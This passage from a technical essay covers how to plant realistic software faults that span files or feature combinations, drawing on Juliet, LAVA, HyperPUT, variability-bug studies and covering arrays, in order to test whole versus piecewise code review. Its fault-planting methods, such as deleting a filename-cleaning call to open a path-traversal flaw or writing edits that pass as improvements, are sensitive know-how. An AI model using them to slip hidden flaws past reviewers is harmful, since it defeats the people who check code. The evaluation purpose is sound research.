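The merged bugs are larger, changing a median of 11 lines and breaking a median of 15 tests, compared with 3 lines and 4 tests for single functions that a language model had altered on request. Of the merged candidates, 96.9 percent broke at least one test, against 56.0 percent of the single-function candidates. This high yield is to be expected, because the bugs being merged were already known to break tests. The table uses edits to the website to compare such a merger with the other two types of combination.

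| Pair of edits | First edit alone | Second edit alone | Both edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly subsuming: `!=` and `<` in `locked_out()` | Two tests fail | Two tests fail | One test fails |
| Merged: swapped arguments in `login.py`, 60-second sessions in `settings.py` | Lockout test fails | Session test fails | Both tests fail |
| Joint: edits A' and B' to the email code | No test fails | No test fails | Capitals test fails |

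Only the last row describes a joint fault, and running the tests with each edit alone is enough to tell it from a merger ("Proving that the fault fires and that every part is needed" gives the full procedure). Merging bugs in functions that call each other, an alternative Yang and colleagues mention, would not create a joint fault either if each bug already breaks a test.

Mistaking a merged fault for a joint fault would bias the comparison in favour of piecewise review. Suppose a merged fault has one locally visible bug in each of two files, and a reviewer who sees only one file notices its bug half the time. If two reviewers work independently, one on each file, and finding either bug counts as a detection, they will detect the merged fault 75 percent of the time. That is higher than the 50 percent rate for either bug alone, even though neither reviewer needed to know anything about the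 other file.

### Edits that show and edits that do nothing

Rules have the advantage of being easy to apply and repeatable. The full set of interface operators would generate 169,141 mutants for SPACE, about 38 for each line of code. Another team that applied the same operators to the same program would get the same mutants, which isn't guaranteed with a language model.

Many of these mutants are one-line edits that a reader can recognise without leaving the file. Some fail before the callee runs. A C compiler that has seen the callee's declaration rejects a call with a missing argument, and Python raises an error when it reaches the call. None of the studies above asked people to look for mutants by reading, so the share that would pass as cross-boundary faults is unknown. The best candidates are edits whose correctness depends on a convention that the callee sets, such as swapped arguments.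 Another example is ArgIncDec's `locked_out(user.failures + 1, user.limit)`, which locks people out one attempt early but could easily pass for a deliberate way to count the attempt in progress.

Other mutants leave the program's behaviour unchanged. *Effectively Sampling Higher Order Mutants Using Causal Effect* (2021) cites a study by Offutt in which about 10 percent of single mutants were equivalent to the original program, but only about 1 percent of pairs were. This is the expected rate if a pair is equivalent only when both of its edits are, since 10 percent of 10 percent is 1 percent. Random pairing yields so few joint faults partly because a joint fault needs two edits that are each harmless alone, and only about one random pair in a hundred would meet that condition.

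Mutation testers discard equivalent mutants, but these are worth keeping when building joint faults. One of Pitest's operators replaces a call with its argument, which would turn `find(normalise(typed))` in `sign_in()` into `find(typed)`. This has no effect if the sign-in form already trims spaces, because `find()` ignores capitals. Combined with edit B', which makes `find()` compare addresses exactly, the mutant locks Ann out again when she types a capital.

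## Planting faults along a data path that crosses files

The operators in the last section alter a value at a single call. In a data-path fault, the value may pass through several files before it does harm, so whoever plants the fault has to know the whole route. Security researchers have built large sets of such faults to test automatic tools. Some of their methods also work for testing reviewers, but others leave traces that a reader would notice at once.

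### Sources, sinks and taint tracking

A source is a place where data controlled by someone outside the program comes in. A sink is an operation that can do damage if it receives such data. In the picture-upload example, the source is the picture's name in `upload.py` and the sink is `open()` in `storage.py`. A sound version of the website would clean the name on the way:

```python
# upload.py
name = os.path.basename(form.picture.name)    # drops any folders
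save(name, form.picture.data)

# storage.py, inside save()
open("pictures/" + name, "wb").write(data)
```

Taint tracking follows data from source to sink. A tool marks data as tainted where it enters, and also marks any value the program computes from a tainted one. If a tainted value reaches a sink and nothing has cleaned it, the tool reports a flaw. Static taint tracking analyses the code, while dynamic taint tracking follows the data as the program runs on a particular input.

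Someone planting a fault can use the same technique to find an existing route and then remove the step that makes it safe, which here is the call to `os.path.basename()`.

### Juliet: one weakness, many routes

The Juliet test suite for C and C++ is a collection of small test cases, each built around one known type of flaw. The US National Security Agency wrote it to test static analysis tools, which look for flaws without running the code. Version 1.2 has 61,387 test cases, according to the NSA's *Juliet Test Suite v1.2 for C/C++ User Guide* (2012). The agency generated most of them by combining a flaw with a numbered "flow variant", which determines how the program reaches the flaw. Variant 01 is the flaw in its simplest form. Variants 02 to 22 wrap it in constructs such as conditions and loops, and those from 31 upwards send the data along different routes.

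One of the flaws is a buffer over-read, in which a program reads past the end of a block of memory. In simplified form, variant 01 looks like this:

```c
void bad() {
    char *data = malloc(50);             // source: a small block
    memset(data, 'A', 49);
    data[49] = '\0';

    char dest[100];
    memset(dest, 'C', 99);
    dest[99] = '\0';
    memcpy(dest, data, strlen(dest));    // sink: reads 99 characters
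}
```

Juliet uses "source" loosely, since nothing here comes from outside the program. The source is whatever makes the data dangerous, in this case a block of 50 characters where the sink reads 99. Variant 53 spreads the same flaw over four files:

```c
// a.c
void bad() {
    char *data = malloc(50);
    memset(data, 'A', 49);
    data[49] = '\0';
    sink_b(data);
}

// b.c
void sink_b(char *data) { sink_c(data); }

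// c.c
void sink_c(char *data) { sink_d(data); }

// d.c
void sink_d(char *data) {
    char dest[100];
    memset(dest, 'C', 99);
    dest[99] = '\0';
    memcpy(dest, data, strlen(dest));
}
```

`a.c` fills a block of memory correctly, and `d.c` copies 99 characters from that block, whose size isn't visible in `d.c`. The files in between only pass the pointer along.

The source and the sink stay the same while the route between them changes. In NIST's *Juliet C/C++ 1.3.1 with extra support*, the descriptions of variants 51, 52 and 53 of this over-read differ only in the line about the route. If a tool finds the flaw in variant 51 but misses it in variant 53, the longer route is probably why.

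Several variants also come in pairs that differ mainly in whether the data crosses a file boundary:

| How the data travels | Within one file | Between two files |
|---|---|---|
| As an argument | 41 | 51 |
| As a returned value | 42 | 61 |
| Through a C++ reference | 43 | 62 |
| As an argument to a function called through a pointer | 44 | 65 |
| Through a global variable | 45 | 68 |

These pairs are a good model for a seeded set. Variants 41 and 51 both have two functions and one call, so a difference in a reviewer's results on them would be due to the file boundary rather than to the extra function. Variants 52, 53 and 54 extend the data path to three, four and five files.

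Juliet also includes two kinds of safe version. In one, a safe source feeds the unsafe sink. For the over-read, `a.c` allocates a large enough block and `d.c` stays the same. In the other, an unsafe source feeds a safe sink. A copy of Juliet on Hugging Face has an example with both kinds. One file reads a number from the keyboard and another subtracts 1 from it, which underflows if the number is already the smallest its type can hold. One safe version sets the number to -2, and the other checks for the smallest number before subtracting.

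Such a flaw has the structure of a joint fault. Its parts are the unsafe source and the unsafe sink, and their safe versions are the harmless twins. Of the four combinations a joint fault requires, only the safe source with the safe sink is missing, and it is easy to write.

Reviewers can't use the test cases as they stand, because function names contain "bad" or "good" and comments point out the flaw. Renaming the functions and deleting the comments may not be enough. Brust, Sonnekalb and Gruner (2021), in *ROMEO*, compiled Juliet into machine code and replaced the telling names with random ones, in order to train a model to find flaws. They noticed that in some flow variants, one could tell a safe function from a faulty one merely by whether any other functions came with it. They removed the functions that caused this problem. ("Assembling a set of faults for a fair comparison of whole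 and piecewise review" covers general tests for such telltale signs.)

Their experiment also somewhat supports the idea that dividing code hides flaws. The model was better at detecting flaws that span functions when it also received the code of the called functions. But it was a trained classifier working on machine code, so we can infer little from the size of the effect about human reviewers or current language models.

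A more basic problem is that Juliet's test cases average about 140 lines, and nobody would divide a program that short among several reviewers. To test piecewise review, an experimenter has to put the flaw into a large program. The NSA considered doing this and decided against it, because it expected the work to be too complex and to cover fewer types of flaw.

### LAVA: connecting unused input to a later operation

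*LAVA* (2016), by Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues, describes a tool that automatically plants flaws in real C programs. LAVA runs the program on an ordinary input with dynamic taint tracking and gives each input byte its own label. The labels show which input bytes went into any value LAVA examines.

The tool looks for data that are "dead, uncomplicated and available", meaning that they can be changed without affecting what the program does and are still close to the input. It uses two measures, taint compute number and liveness. The taint compute number is the depth of the calculation that produces a value from the input. A direct copy scores 0, the sum of two copies scores 1, and a running total in a loop gains 1 with each pass. Liveness is the number of branches that have depended on an input byte. Changing a byte with a liveness of 0 should not send the program down a different path.

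Suppose a program loads a picture using this function, and `version`, `camera` and `rows` are direct copies of bytes in the picture file:

```c
void load(int version, int camera, int rows, char *from, char *to) {
    int checksum = version + camera;
    if (version != 2) return;
    for (int i = 0; i < rows; i++)
        checksum += from[i];
    memcpy(to, from, rows);
}
```

By the time `memcpy()` runs, the program has branched on `version` once and on `rows` in every pass through the loop. `checksum` is the result of a long calculation. Only `camera` scores 0 on both measures, so LAVA would choose it.

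Next, LAVA needs an attack point, which is a later operation where the value could do damage. In the 2016 version, this is always a function call with an argument that is a pointer or a whole number. LAVA adds the chosen value to that argument, but only if the value equals a particular "magic" number:

```c
memcpy(to + (camera == 0x6c617661) * camera, from, rows);
```

In C, a comparison evaluates to 1 if true and 0 if false. The program therefore copies the data to the right place unless `camera` holds the magic number, which spells "lava" in character codes. If it does, the program tries to write to an address about 1.8 billion bytes further on. LAVA then recompiles the program and runs it on two inputs, the original and a version altered to contain the magic number. The flaw counts as valid if the program crashes on the altered input. The original never caused a crash in the experiments,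 so this pair of inputs works much like an oracle test.

If the value is not available at the attack point, LAVA saves it and retrieves it later. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues give an example that crosses files, from a program called `file` that identifies file types. Simplified, the two edits are:

```c
lava_set(first_four_bytes);                              /* encodings.c */
&info + lava_get() * (lava_get() == 0x6c617661)          /* readcdf.c   */
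```

Each edit is harmless without the other. The first only stores a number, and the second adds zero if nothing has been stored. But this would still be a poor fault for testing piecewise review, because someone who reads `readcdf.c` without seeing `encodings.c` can object to a pointer that moves when a stored number has one special value.

### How many flaws LAVA planted and how many the tools found

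LAVA found far more places for flaws than the researchers could test. They tried 2,000 candidates, chosen at random, in each of four programs:

| Program | Lines of C | Candidates | Share of tested candidates that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| file | 10,809 | 17,518 | 38.7% |
| readelf | 21,052 | 276,367 | 53.2% |
| bash | 98,871 | 447,645 | 9.6% |
| tshark | 2,186,252 | 1,240,777 | 17.7% |

LAVA has planted more than 4,000 flaws, and Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues estimated that nearly 400,000 of the candidates in these four programs would work. Candidates with a low taint compute number and low liveness were more likely to work. When both measures were below 10, 51.9 percent of candidates worked. When the compute number was below 10 but liveness was 1,000 or more, 11.9 percent did. No candidate with a compute number of 10 or more worked.

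The flaws were spread unevenly through the code. In `tshark`, which analyses network traffic, the candidates involved only 122 source files, or 9.6 percent of the total. The study used a single input for each program, and dynamic tracking can't find routes in code that never runs. Planting faults in many modules this way therefore requires inputs that exercise many modules. The study doesn't separately count the flaws whose two ends lie in different files.

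The researchers then tested two unnamed bug-finding tools. One was a fuzzer, which runs a program on many randomly altered inputs and favours those that reach new code. The other used symbolic execution, which treats the input as an unknown and solves for values that would lead to a crash. Given five hours per program, the two tools together found 41 of 2,265 flaws in four small utilities, or 1.8 percent.

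That figure depends heavily on one utility, `who`, which contained 2,136 of the flaws. The tools found 18 of those, compared with 23 of the 129 flaws (18 percent) in the other three utilities. Many flaws in `who` also shared an attack point, and once the symbolic tool had found one flaw at a given point, it was unlikely to look for another there. A seeded set needs a limit on how many faults come from one place, so that a single file doesn't dominate the overall result.

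The detection rate also depended partly on how the researchers had chosen to trigger the flaws. In a separate set of 69 flaws in `file`, some fired on one exact number and others on any number within a range. The fuzzer found none of the flaws that needed an exact number, but it found 79 percent of those with a range of about two million.

LAVA also introduced unintended flaws. Some of the code it added to save values for later use accessed memory unsafely, and the tools under test found a few of these mistakes. The researchers had to remove them and run the tests again. In a review experiment, an unintended flaw would make a correct report look like a false alarm.

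### Keeping the route and changing the edit

For testing reviewers, the most useful part of LAVA is its method of finding data paths. An experimenter could trace a value from one file to another, then remove a check that protects the path instead of adding a magic number. In the LAVA paper, Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues discuss a similar idea by Keromytis, which uses symbolic execution to find paths that would be dangerous if not for a single check. They agreed that the resulting flaws would look like a programmer's oversight, but rejected the method because each flaw would take too much computation. That objection is serious for someone who wants thousands of flaws, but much less so for someone who needs fifty and can trace the paths with ordinary test inputs.

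On the website, one could upload a picture with an unusual name, record every function that handles the name, and find the call to `os.path.basename()` that runs before the name reaches `open()`. Removing that call leaves no strange code in either file. If `storage.py` also cleans the name, one has to remove both checks to cause harm, which makes this a joint fault like the one with the lower-casing of email addresses. Uploading a file named `../settings.py` then serves as the oracle test.

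A route that needs no added code also avoids a conflict between LAVA's measure of realism and the distance often wanted in cross-file faults. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues considered a flaw more realistic if the program used the chosen value soon after LAVA picked it up, because the data then spent little time in the artificial link. A large share of candidates did well on this measure. But placing the two ends of a fault farther apart generally lengthens LAVA's artificial link.

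### HyperPUT: faults made to order

*HyperPUT* (Felici, Pozzi and Furia, 2024) generates whole programs with chosen characteristics, whereas Juliet's variants are fixed in advance and LAVA depends on what a program does with its input. HyperPUT starts with a statement that fails and wraps it in layers of code. Each layer does one of five things: compares two numbers, compares two strings, runs a loop, checks for a palindrome, or counts a character in a string. The user chooses the types of layer and their order, and HyperPUT also produces an input that gets through every layer to the fault.

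The researchers generated 455 programs with between 1 and 1,000 layers and ran three tools on each for an hour. At least one tool found the fault in 67.8 percent of the programs with ten layers or fewer. No tool found a fault behind 100 or 1,000 layers. If all the faults in a set are easy to find, or all are impossible, the set can't separate good tools from bad ones. Adjusting the number of layers is a simple way to avoid both problems.

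Further programs, each with a single type of layer, showed what caused trouble for each tool. KLEE, which uses symbolic execution, handled string comparisons well but struggled with number comparisons, because the program converted text to a number with `atoll()`, a library function whose code KLEE could not access. This is a small example of a boundary hiding information a tool needs, even though every HyperPUT program consists of a single function.

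Felici and colleagues left multi-function, multi-file programs to future work. Putting each layer in its own file would be easy, but it would not by itself create a cross-boundary fault, because the failing statement would still look wrong to anyone who read the last file. To create one, the layers would have to carry a value whose danger depends on an earlier file, as in Juliet.

### The objection that such faults are artificial

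Critics doubt that results on these collections apply to real software. The NSA itself warned that tools may report flaws in Juliet's simple code that they would rarely report in natural code. It added that each type of flaw appears equally often in Juliet, however common it is in practice, so tools with similar scores there may perform very differently elsewhere. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues made a related criticism of STONESOUP, for which researchers had spliced 164 snippets of faulty code into larger programs. The snippets took their data from extra files and settings rather than from the program's normal input, and the data traveled only a short way to reach the flaw.

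Researchers usually defend planted faults by arguing that real flaws are scarce and make it hard to score tools. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues cite an earlier set of 14 well-documented real flaws that took about six months to assemble. The NSA found it difficult to compile a full list of flaws in natural code, because only manual review can find the ones that every tool misses. It also often took too long to decide whether a tool's report was correct. Planted faults solve both problems, because the experimenter knows where they are.

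This is a good defence when comparing two tools on the same faults. It is weaker when comparing whole and piecewise review, because an artificial fault does not affect both sides equally. If a magic number reveals the fault within one file, dividing the code will seem to have no effect on detection, just as with flipped operators. Artificial style is less of a problem in Juliet's paired variants once the labels are removed, because the same odd code appears on both sides of the comparison.

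LAVA uses magic numbers so that each flaw fires on very few inputs. Otherwise anyone who ran the program would find it. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues recommended mixing several kinds of trigger in a full evaluation, because the choice of trigger favours some tools over others. For example, a fuzzer that can't guess four bytes at once may succeed if the program compares them one at a time. If reviewers will read the code, the trigger should instead be an input that the program would plausibly mishandle, such as a file name containing `../`, so that no special number has to appear in the code.

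Language models may also have seen the answers during training. NIST's *Juliet Test Suite for C/C++ version 1.3* (2017) is in the public domain, and the Hugging Face copy puts the safe and faulty versions of each file side by side. Even a model that has never seen a particular test case may have learned its template. Brust and colleagues cite three studies in which detectors trained and tested on parts of Juliet reached 96 to 97 percent accuracy. Their own study assigned examples to training and testing at random, so a model could train on variant 51 of a flaw and be tested on variant 52.

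One way to prevent a model from memorising where the faults are is to keep making new ones. *Large-Scale Automated Vulnerability Addition and the Search for Truth* (2016) proposes giving developers fresh sets of unknown flaws on demand and grading their results automatically. However, a model can still learn what LAVA's edits look like, and it can search for `lava_get` without understanding the data path. Harmless twins, in which the experimenter has made the source safe, can expose this shortcut because such a model would still report the flaw.

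## Planting faults that appear only when features combine

A data-path fault does harm when the wrong input arrives, but a feature interaction also depends on the program's settings. For example, Ann's child ends up in Ann's account only on a site that has switched on both family accounts and the merging of tagged addresses. Anyone who plants such a fault therefore has to check that it appears under the intended settings and no others.

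### Features, configurations and interactions

*Variability Bugs in Highly-Configurable Systems* (Abal, Melo and colleagues, 2017) defines a feature as a unit of functionality added to a program's core. A configuration turns each feature on or off. A feature model is the set of rules that determines which configurations are allowed, for instance that one feature requires another. Features interact when one affects what another does, intentionally or not. A variability bug occurs in some configurations but not in others.

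Here is one of the study's examples, slightly shortened. In C, the compiler includes the lines between `#ifdef INCR` and `#endif` only if the option `INCR` is on.

```c
int x = 1;
#ifdef INCR
x = x + 1;
#endif
#ifdef DECR
x = x - 1;
#endif
printf("%d\n", 2 / x);
```

The program divides by zero if `DECR` is on and `INCR` is off. It works in the other three configurations.

A feature interaction can also do harm without causing a crash. *Learning Feature Interactions With and Without Specifications* (Khoshmanesh, Yavuz and Lutz, 2021) describes an email program with one feature that encrypts messages and another that forwards them. If the person forwarding an encrypted message doesn't have the next recipient's key, the program sends the message on as plain text. This breaks a security rule even though each feature does its own job.

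### Ninety-eight real bugs

The Variability Bugs Database holds 98 bugs that Abal and colleagues collected from the Linux kernel, the Apache web server, BusyBox (a set of Unix utilities in one program) and Marlin (software that runs 3D printers). They searched each project's history for fixes related to configuration, then worked out by hand which settings make each bug appear and how the program reaches the failure.

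Of the 98 bugs, 41 depend on a single feature and 57 on two to five (35 on two, 17 on three, one on four and four on five). Half of the 98 appear only when at least one feature is off, 45 of them with one feature off and four with two or more off. Testing with every feature on would therefore find only the other 49. Abal and colleagues propose starting with everything on and switching features off one at a time, which would find 94.

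These numbers describe only the collected bugs and may not represent configurable software in general. The researchers wanted a varied sample, gave low priority to bugs with very complex fixes, and could only include bugs that had already been found and fixed. They warn against drawing statistical conclusions. The numbers are a good reason for a seeded set to include faults that appear only when a feature is disabled, but they can't be used to decide how many to include.

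Understanding many of these bugs requires knowledge of distant code. In 30 of the 43 Linux bugs, at least one feature comes from outside the subsystem where the bug occurs. Wąsowski (2018) showed a simplified Linux crash involving three pieces of code. The first creates a record for a terminal, leaves a pointer in it unset, and closes the terminal. If one option is enabled, the closing code passes the pointer to a third function, which dereferences it if another option is enabled. In the real kernel, this bug crosses file and subsystem boundaries.

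Features can also interact within a single file. Abal and colleagues wrote single-function versions of many of the bugs by copying the body of every called function into the main one. The same settings still cause the failure, but a reader can see all the code at once. An experimenter could use this method to make pairs similar to Juliet's, with the same interaction spread across files in one version and contained in a single function in the other.

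### Finding something that two features share

To plant a fault that appears only when two features combine, the experimenter finds something in the code that both features share, makes an edit whose effect depends on both, and then confirms that the failure occurs in exactly the intended configurations.

For the search, *Feature-Interaction Aware Configuration Prioritization for Configurable Code* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) offers a useful way to describe what features share. It presents CoPro, a tool that decides which configurations of a program to test first. For each option, CoPro works out which variables and functions, called program entities, the code declares, assigns, uses or destructs when the option is on, and which when it is off. Two features may interact if they operate on the same entity. If both only use it, neither can affect the other this way, which leaves nine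 kinds of interaction.

CoPro matches these to ten kinds of violation and the settings that might cause each one. Someone planting a fault can use the list in reverse, by choosing a violation and then looking for a suitable shared entity. These are five of the ten:

| One feature | The other feature | Settings that expose the fault | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigns a variable | Uses it | First off, second on | The variable has no proper value |
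| Declares a function | Uses it | First off, second on | The program does not compile |
| Allocates memory | Frees it | First on, second off | Memory leaks |
| Frees memory | Frees it too | Both on | The program frees it twice |
| Frees memory | Uses it | Both on | The program uses memory it has given up |

A Linux driver in the database had the fault in the first row. The pointer `ops` started out null, and the code that gave it a value belonged to the `OF_IRQ` option. With the driver enabled and `OF_IRQ` disabled, the kernel dereferenced the null pointer. Faults like the one in the second row are less useful for testing reviewers, because compiling the program in the right configuration reveals them.

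Shared entities seem to be a common way for features to interact. CoPro ranked a configuration that reveals the bug in its top three for 39 bugs, and in 30 of these the features interacted through shared entities. But these were CoPro's successes, so the share among all interaction bugs could well be lower. CoPro also found 17 interaction bugs that were missing from the database, so a real program may already contain unplanted faults of this kind.

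CoPro does not cover interactions through pointers, arrays, files or databases, which include some of the best models for a seeded fault. In BusyBox's `ls` command, which lists files, one feature sorts an array of entries and another lists folders recursively. The recursive feature frees memory by starting from the first element of the array, assuming it is also the head of a linked list. Khoshmanesh and colleagues explain that sorting breaks this assumption, so memory leaks when both features are on. To find unwritten assumptions like this one about order, an experimenter can list the stored data that each feature reads and writes, and look for overlaps.

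### Making the edit and the test

On the website, `tags.py` and `family.py` both work on email addresses. Suppose that the sound version forms a child's address by putting "child." in front of the parent's, and that the planted edit uses a tag instead:

```python
child.email = "child." + parent.email                 # family.py, sound
child.email = parent.email.replace("@", "+child@")    # family.py, planted
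```

The edit looks like an improvement because many mail services would deliver "ann+child@x.org" to Ann's own mailbox. It does harm only because `tags.py` turns that address into "ann@x.org" when the child signs in, so the contract violation matters only if both features are on. An experimenter could split the fault across two edits, but would then also have to test every subset of the edits (see "Proving that the fault fires and that every part is needed").

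The oracle test must have a right answer in every configuration, including those without children:

```python
def test_everyone_reaches_their_own_account():
    sign_up("ann@x.org")
    ann = sign_in("ann@x.org")
    people = [ann]
    if FAMILY:
        people.append(add_child(ann))    # returns the child's account
    for person in people:
        assert sign_in(person.email) is person
```

With family accounts off, the test checks only Ann. A simpler test that always created a child would fail whenever family accounts were off, for a reason unrelated to the fault.

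### Counting configurations

A site with *n* on-off options has 2<sup>*n*</sup> configurations if every combination is allowed. A fault that needs *k* particular settings appears in 2<sup>*n−k*</sup> of them, because the remaining options can take any value. Ten options give 1,024 configurations. A fault that needs two particular settings appears in 256 of these, or a quarter, and one that needs five appears in 32, or about 3 percent.

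For the child's account, the test should therefore fail in 256 configurations and pass in 768. If it fails in 512, one setting is probably enough to cause the failure, and if it fails in 128, a third option probably matters too. The wrong pair of settings would also produce 256 failures, so the experimenter should compare the configurations that failed with the intended ones. The sound version has to pass in all 1,024. If each run takes a second, testing one version in every configuration takes about 17 minutes.

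*A Variability Fault Localization Approach for Software Product Lines* (Nguyen, Ngo and colleagues, 2021) defines more exactly when settings cause a failure. Let *B* be a set of settings, such as "family accounts on, tag merging on". *B* is a cause if every configuration that contains *B* fails and no smaller part of *B* has that property. A seeded fault should also leave every configuration without *B* passing.

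When there are too many options to test every configuration, one can start from a failing configuration and switch one option at a time. If the test passes after a switch, the failure depends on that option. For ten options, this takes 11 runs, including the initial failing run.

The shortcut can miss an option if another can take its place. In one Linux bug from the database, the kernel allocates an array of locks if it supports several processors or if either of two debugging options is on. It then fails to free the array if a certain memory option is on. If multiprocessor support and a debugging option are both on, switching off either one alone doesn't stop the leak, so both would look irrelevant.

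### Covering arrays

A covering array is a set of test configurations chosen so that every combination of settings for any *t* options appears in at least one of them. *t* is the array's strength, and testing with an array of strength two is called pairwise testing. Ten two-valued options form 45 pairs with four possible settings each, so a pairwise array has to include 180 pairs of settings.

It needs only six tests to do so. For *k* on-off options, *Upper bounds on the size of covering arrays* (2016) gives the minimum as the smallest *N* for which *k* is no larger than the number of ways to choose ⌈*N*/2⌉ things from *N* − 1. Five tests are enough for four options, because there are four ways to choose three things from four. Six tests are enough for ten options, because there are ten ways to choose three things from five. Here is such an array, with 1 for on and 0 for off:

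| Test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Test A has every option off. Each option is on in three of the other five tests, and no two options have the same three. Any two groups of three out of five must overlap, so every pair of options is on together in at least one test. Because the groups differ, each option in a pair is also on in at least one test where the other is off.

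If a program passes all six tests, no single setting or pair of settings is enough to cause the failure that the tests are designed to detect, but a combination of three might be. No test has options 1, 2 and 10 on together, so a program with a fault that needs all three would pass every test, even though the fault appears in 128 configurations.

Six passes show that the planted fault needs at least three settings, and a seventh run with options 1, 2 and 10 on shows whether it fires. The seven runs don't rule out that some other set of three settings triggers it by accident.

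A three-way array rules out every cause that involves up to three settings. For ten options, 13 tests are enough to cover all 960 three-way combinations. In general, if every test in an array of strength *t* passes, that rules out any cause of *t* or fewer settings, provided that the tests would notice the failure. *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2023) cites earlier findings that pairwise testing can detect about half of software faults and six-way testing more than 99 percent. But higher strength can require many more tests. According to Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, a six-way sample for Linux can include more than 500,000 configurations.

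A failed test in a covering array doesn't identify the settings responsible. If only test D fails, the cause could be any of the 15 pairs of settings that appear in D and in no other test. A locating array solves this when only one interaction is faulty, because no two interactions appear in exactly the same tests. With a seeded fault, the experimenter already knows the intended cause and can check it by switching its settings one at a time.

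Switching features off one at a time, as Abal and colleagues propose, misses different combinations. With ten options, it covers 135 of the 180 pairs of settings, because no two options are ever off together. But seven of its ten tests have options 1, 2 and 10 all on, so it would catch the fault that the six-test array misses. Abal and colleagues cite a comparison by Medeiros and colleagues in which this strategy found more bugs than pairwise testing in large systems.

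### A benchmark of seeded faults in product lines

A software product line is a family of programs built from a common set of features, and each configuration produces one product. Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Variability Fault Localization*, planted faults in six Java product lines to test tools that try to locate faulty lines of code. Their benchmark has 1,570 faulty versions, 338 with one fault and 1,232 with two or three. The product lines are small, with 143 to 3,460 lines of code and 6 to 27 features.

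The researchers chose products with a covering array of strength four. For each product, they used EvoSuite to generate tests that recorded its original behaviour. They then applied random mutations to the shared source code, rebuilt the same products and ran each one's tests. They kept a mutation if some products failed and others passed. Giving each product its own tests avoids running a test in a configuration where it makes no sense.

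For the versions with several bugs, Ngo and colleagues undid the mutations one at a time and checked that some products still failed until the last mutation was undone. These versions therefore contain separate bugs rather than a single fault that depends on several mutations together.

To find which features a bug depends on, they took a failing product and switched each feature on or off in turn. The number of features that mattered ranged from 1 to 25 and was seven or fewer in about 76 percent of cases. In one product line, a database for exams, the average was only 1.1, so most of its bugs involved little or no interaction between features.

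A fault that appears only under a combination of settings can still be obvious to someone reading one feature. Nguyen, Ngo and colleagues give an example from the benchmark's elevator program, in which a feature that should stop an overloaded elevator checks whether the weight equals the maximum, not whether it equals or exceeds it. The failure appears only when weighing and overload protection are on and a stricter limit of two-thirds of capacity is off. But anyone who reads the overload check can see that it lets a heavier elevator move. The benchmark's selection rule does not exclude such faults (see "Proving that no single piece gives the fault away").

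The same example shows how a sample of configurations can mislead. The illustration uses seven products, and the failure occurs in two of them. None of the seven has weighing off, overload protection on and the stricter limit off, so the last two settings seem to be enough to cause the failure, with no sign that weighing matters. Testing one more product, with that missing combination, would show whether it does.

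Weak tests cause a similar problem, because a product can pass if its tests never reach the fault. In the benchmark's largest product line, the tests ran only 42.9 percent of statements on average. Nguyen, Ngo and colleagues later found that in 53 of the 1,570 versions, even the product with every optional feature off failed. Those faults may be present in every product, and so may not be variability bugs.

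### Wrong defaults, forbidden combinations and single triggers

If family accounts are off by default and the experimenter runs the oracle test only in the default configuration, the planted edit will seem harmless. Real developers miss bugs this way too. Of the 98 bugs in the database, 42 got into the projects' code even though the compiler would have reported them if somebody had compiled the right configuration. The record of a seeded fault should therefore include the settings that trigger it. Reviewers also need to know which configurations the site supports, or they could reasonably ignore a problem that never occurs on the default site.

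The site's rules may also forbid using tag merging and family accounts together. In that case the child can never end up in Ann's account, and a reviewer who reports no fault is correct. *Rethinking Software Misconfigurations in the Real World* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes misconfigurations, where users choose settings that break a rule, from bugs that can occur even when the settings are valid. Only a failure under valid settings should count as a seeded fault here.

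Such rules can be hard to find, because many projects don't write them down outside the code. The rules also change the counts. If family accounts require a third option, user profiles, only 768 of the 1,024 configurations are valid, and the fault appears in 128 of them instead of 256. IEEE's *Combinatorial Testing* notes that tools for building covering arrays can leave out forbidden combinations.

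In piecewise review, somebody has to decide which reviewer gets the file with the rules about which features can be combined. In the `INCR` and `DECR` example, one valid repair is a rule that allows `DECR` only if `INCR` is on, which leaves the C code unchanged. Developers fixed 38 of the 98 real bugs partly or entirely outside the main code, by changing the feature model or the instructions that decide which code each feature includes. A reviewer without those files can't tell whether a dangerous combination is possible.

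Finally, one feature may cause the failure on its own. Suppose the planted edit had been `child.email = parent.email`. The child would then reach Ann's account whenever family accounts were on, even with tag merging off. The test would still fail with both features on, so that run alone would not reveal the mistake. Running the test with tag merging off would reveal it, as would reading `family.py`, where the parent and child have the same address.

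## Using language models to write realistic cross-file faults

Whoever planted the fault that puts Ann's child in her account had to notice that two features both handle email addresses, then write an edit that looks like an improvement. A language model can attempt both steps in a project too large for the experimenter to read. Since 2025, several groups have used models to plant bugs in real projects, mostly to train coding agents, which are language models that can read files, edit them and run commands. None of them set out to test reviewers, so their results need to be interpreted with some care.

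Their methods all count an altered program as buggy if at least one test that used to pass now fails. This shows that the tests trigger the fault, but a flipped operator can meet this criterion as easily as a broken contract can.

The studies usually measure difficulty by the resolve rate, the share of attempts in which an agent fixes the bug and the tests pass again. The agent has the whole repository and a description of the problem, either in words or as tests to satisfy, whereas a reviewer has to notice the problem unprompted. A low resolve rate is therefore only indirect evidence that reviewers would miss a fault, and it doesn't show whether dividing the code would make them miss it more often.

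### Plain instruction

The simplest procedure is to give an agent a repository, tell it to introduce a bug, and keep the bug if a test fails. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*. Their system, SSR, trains one model in two roles, an injector that plants bugs and a solver that repairs them. When told only to introduce a bug, the injector tended to make superficial one-line changes, such as turning `var = 0` into `var = 1`.

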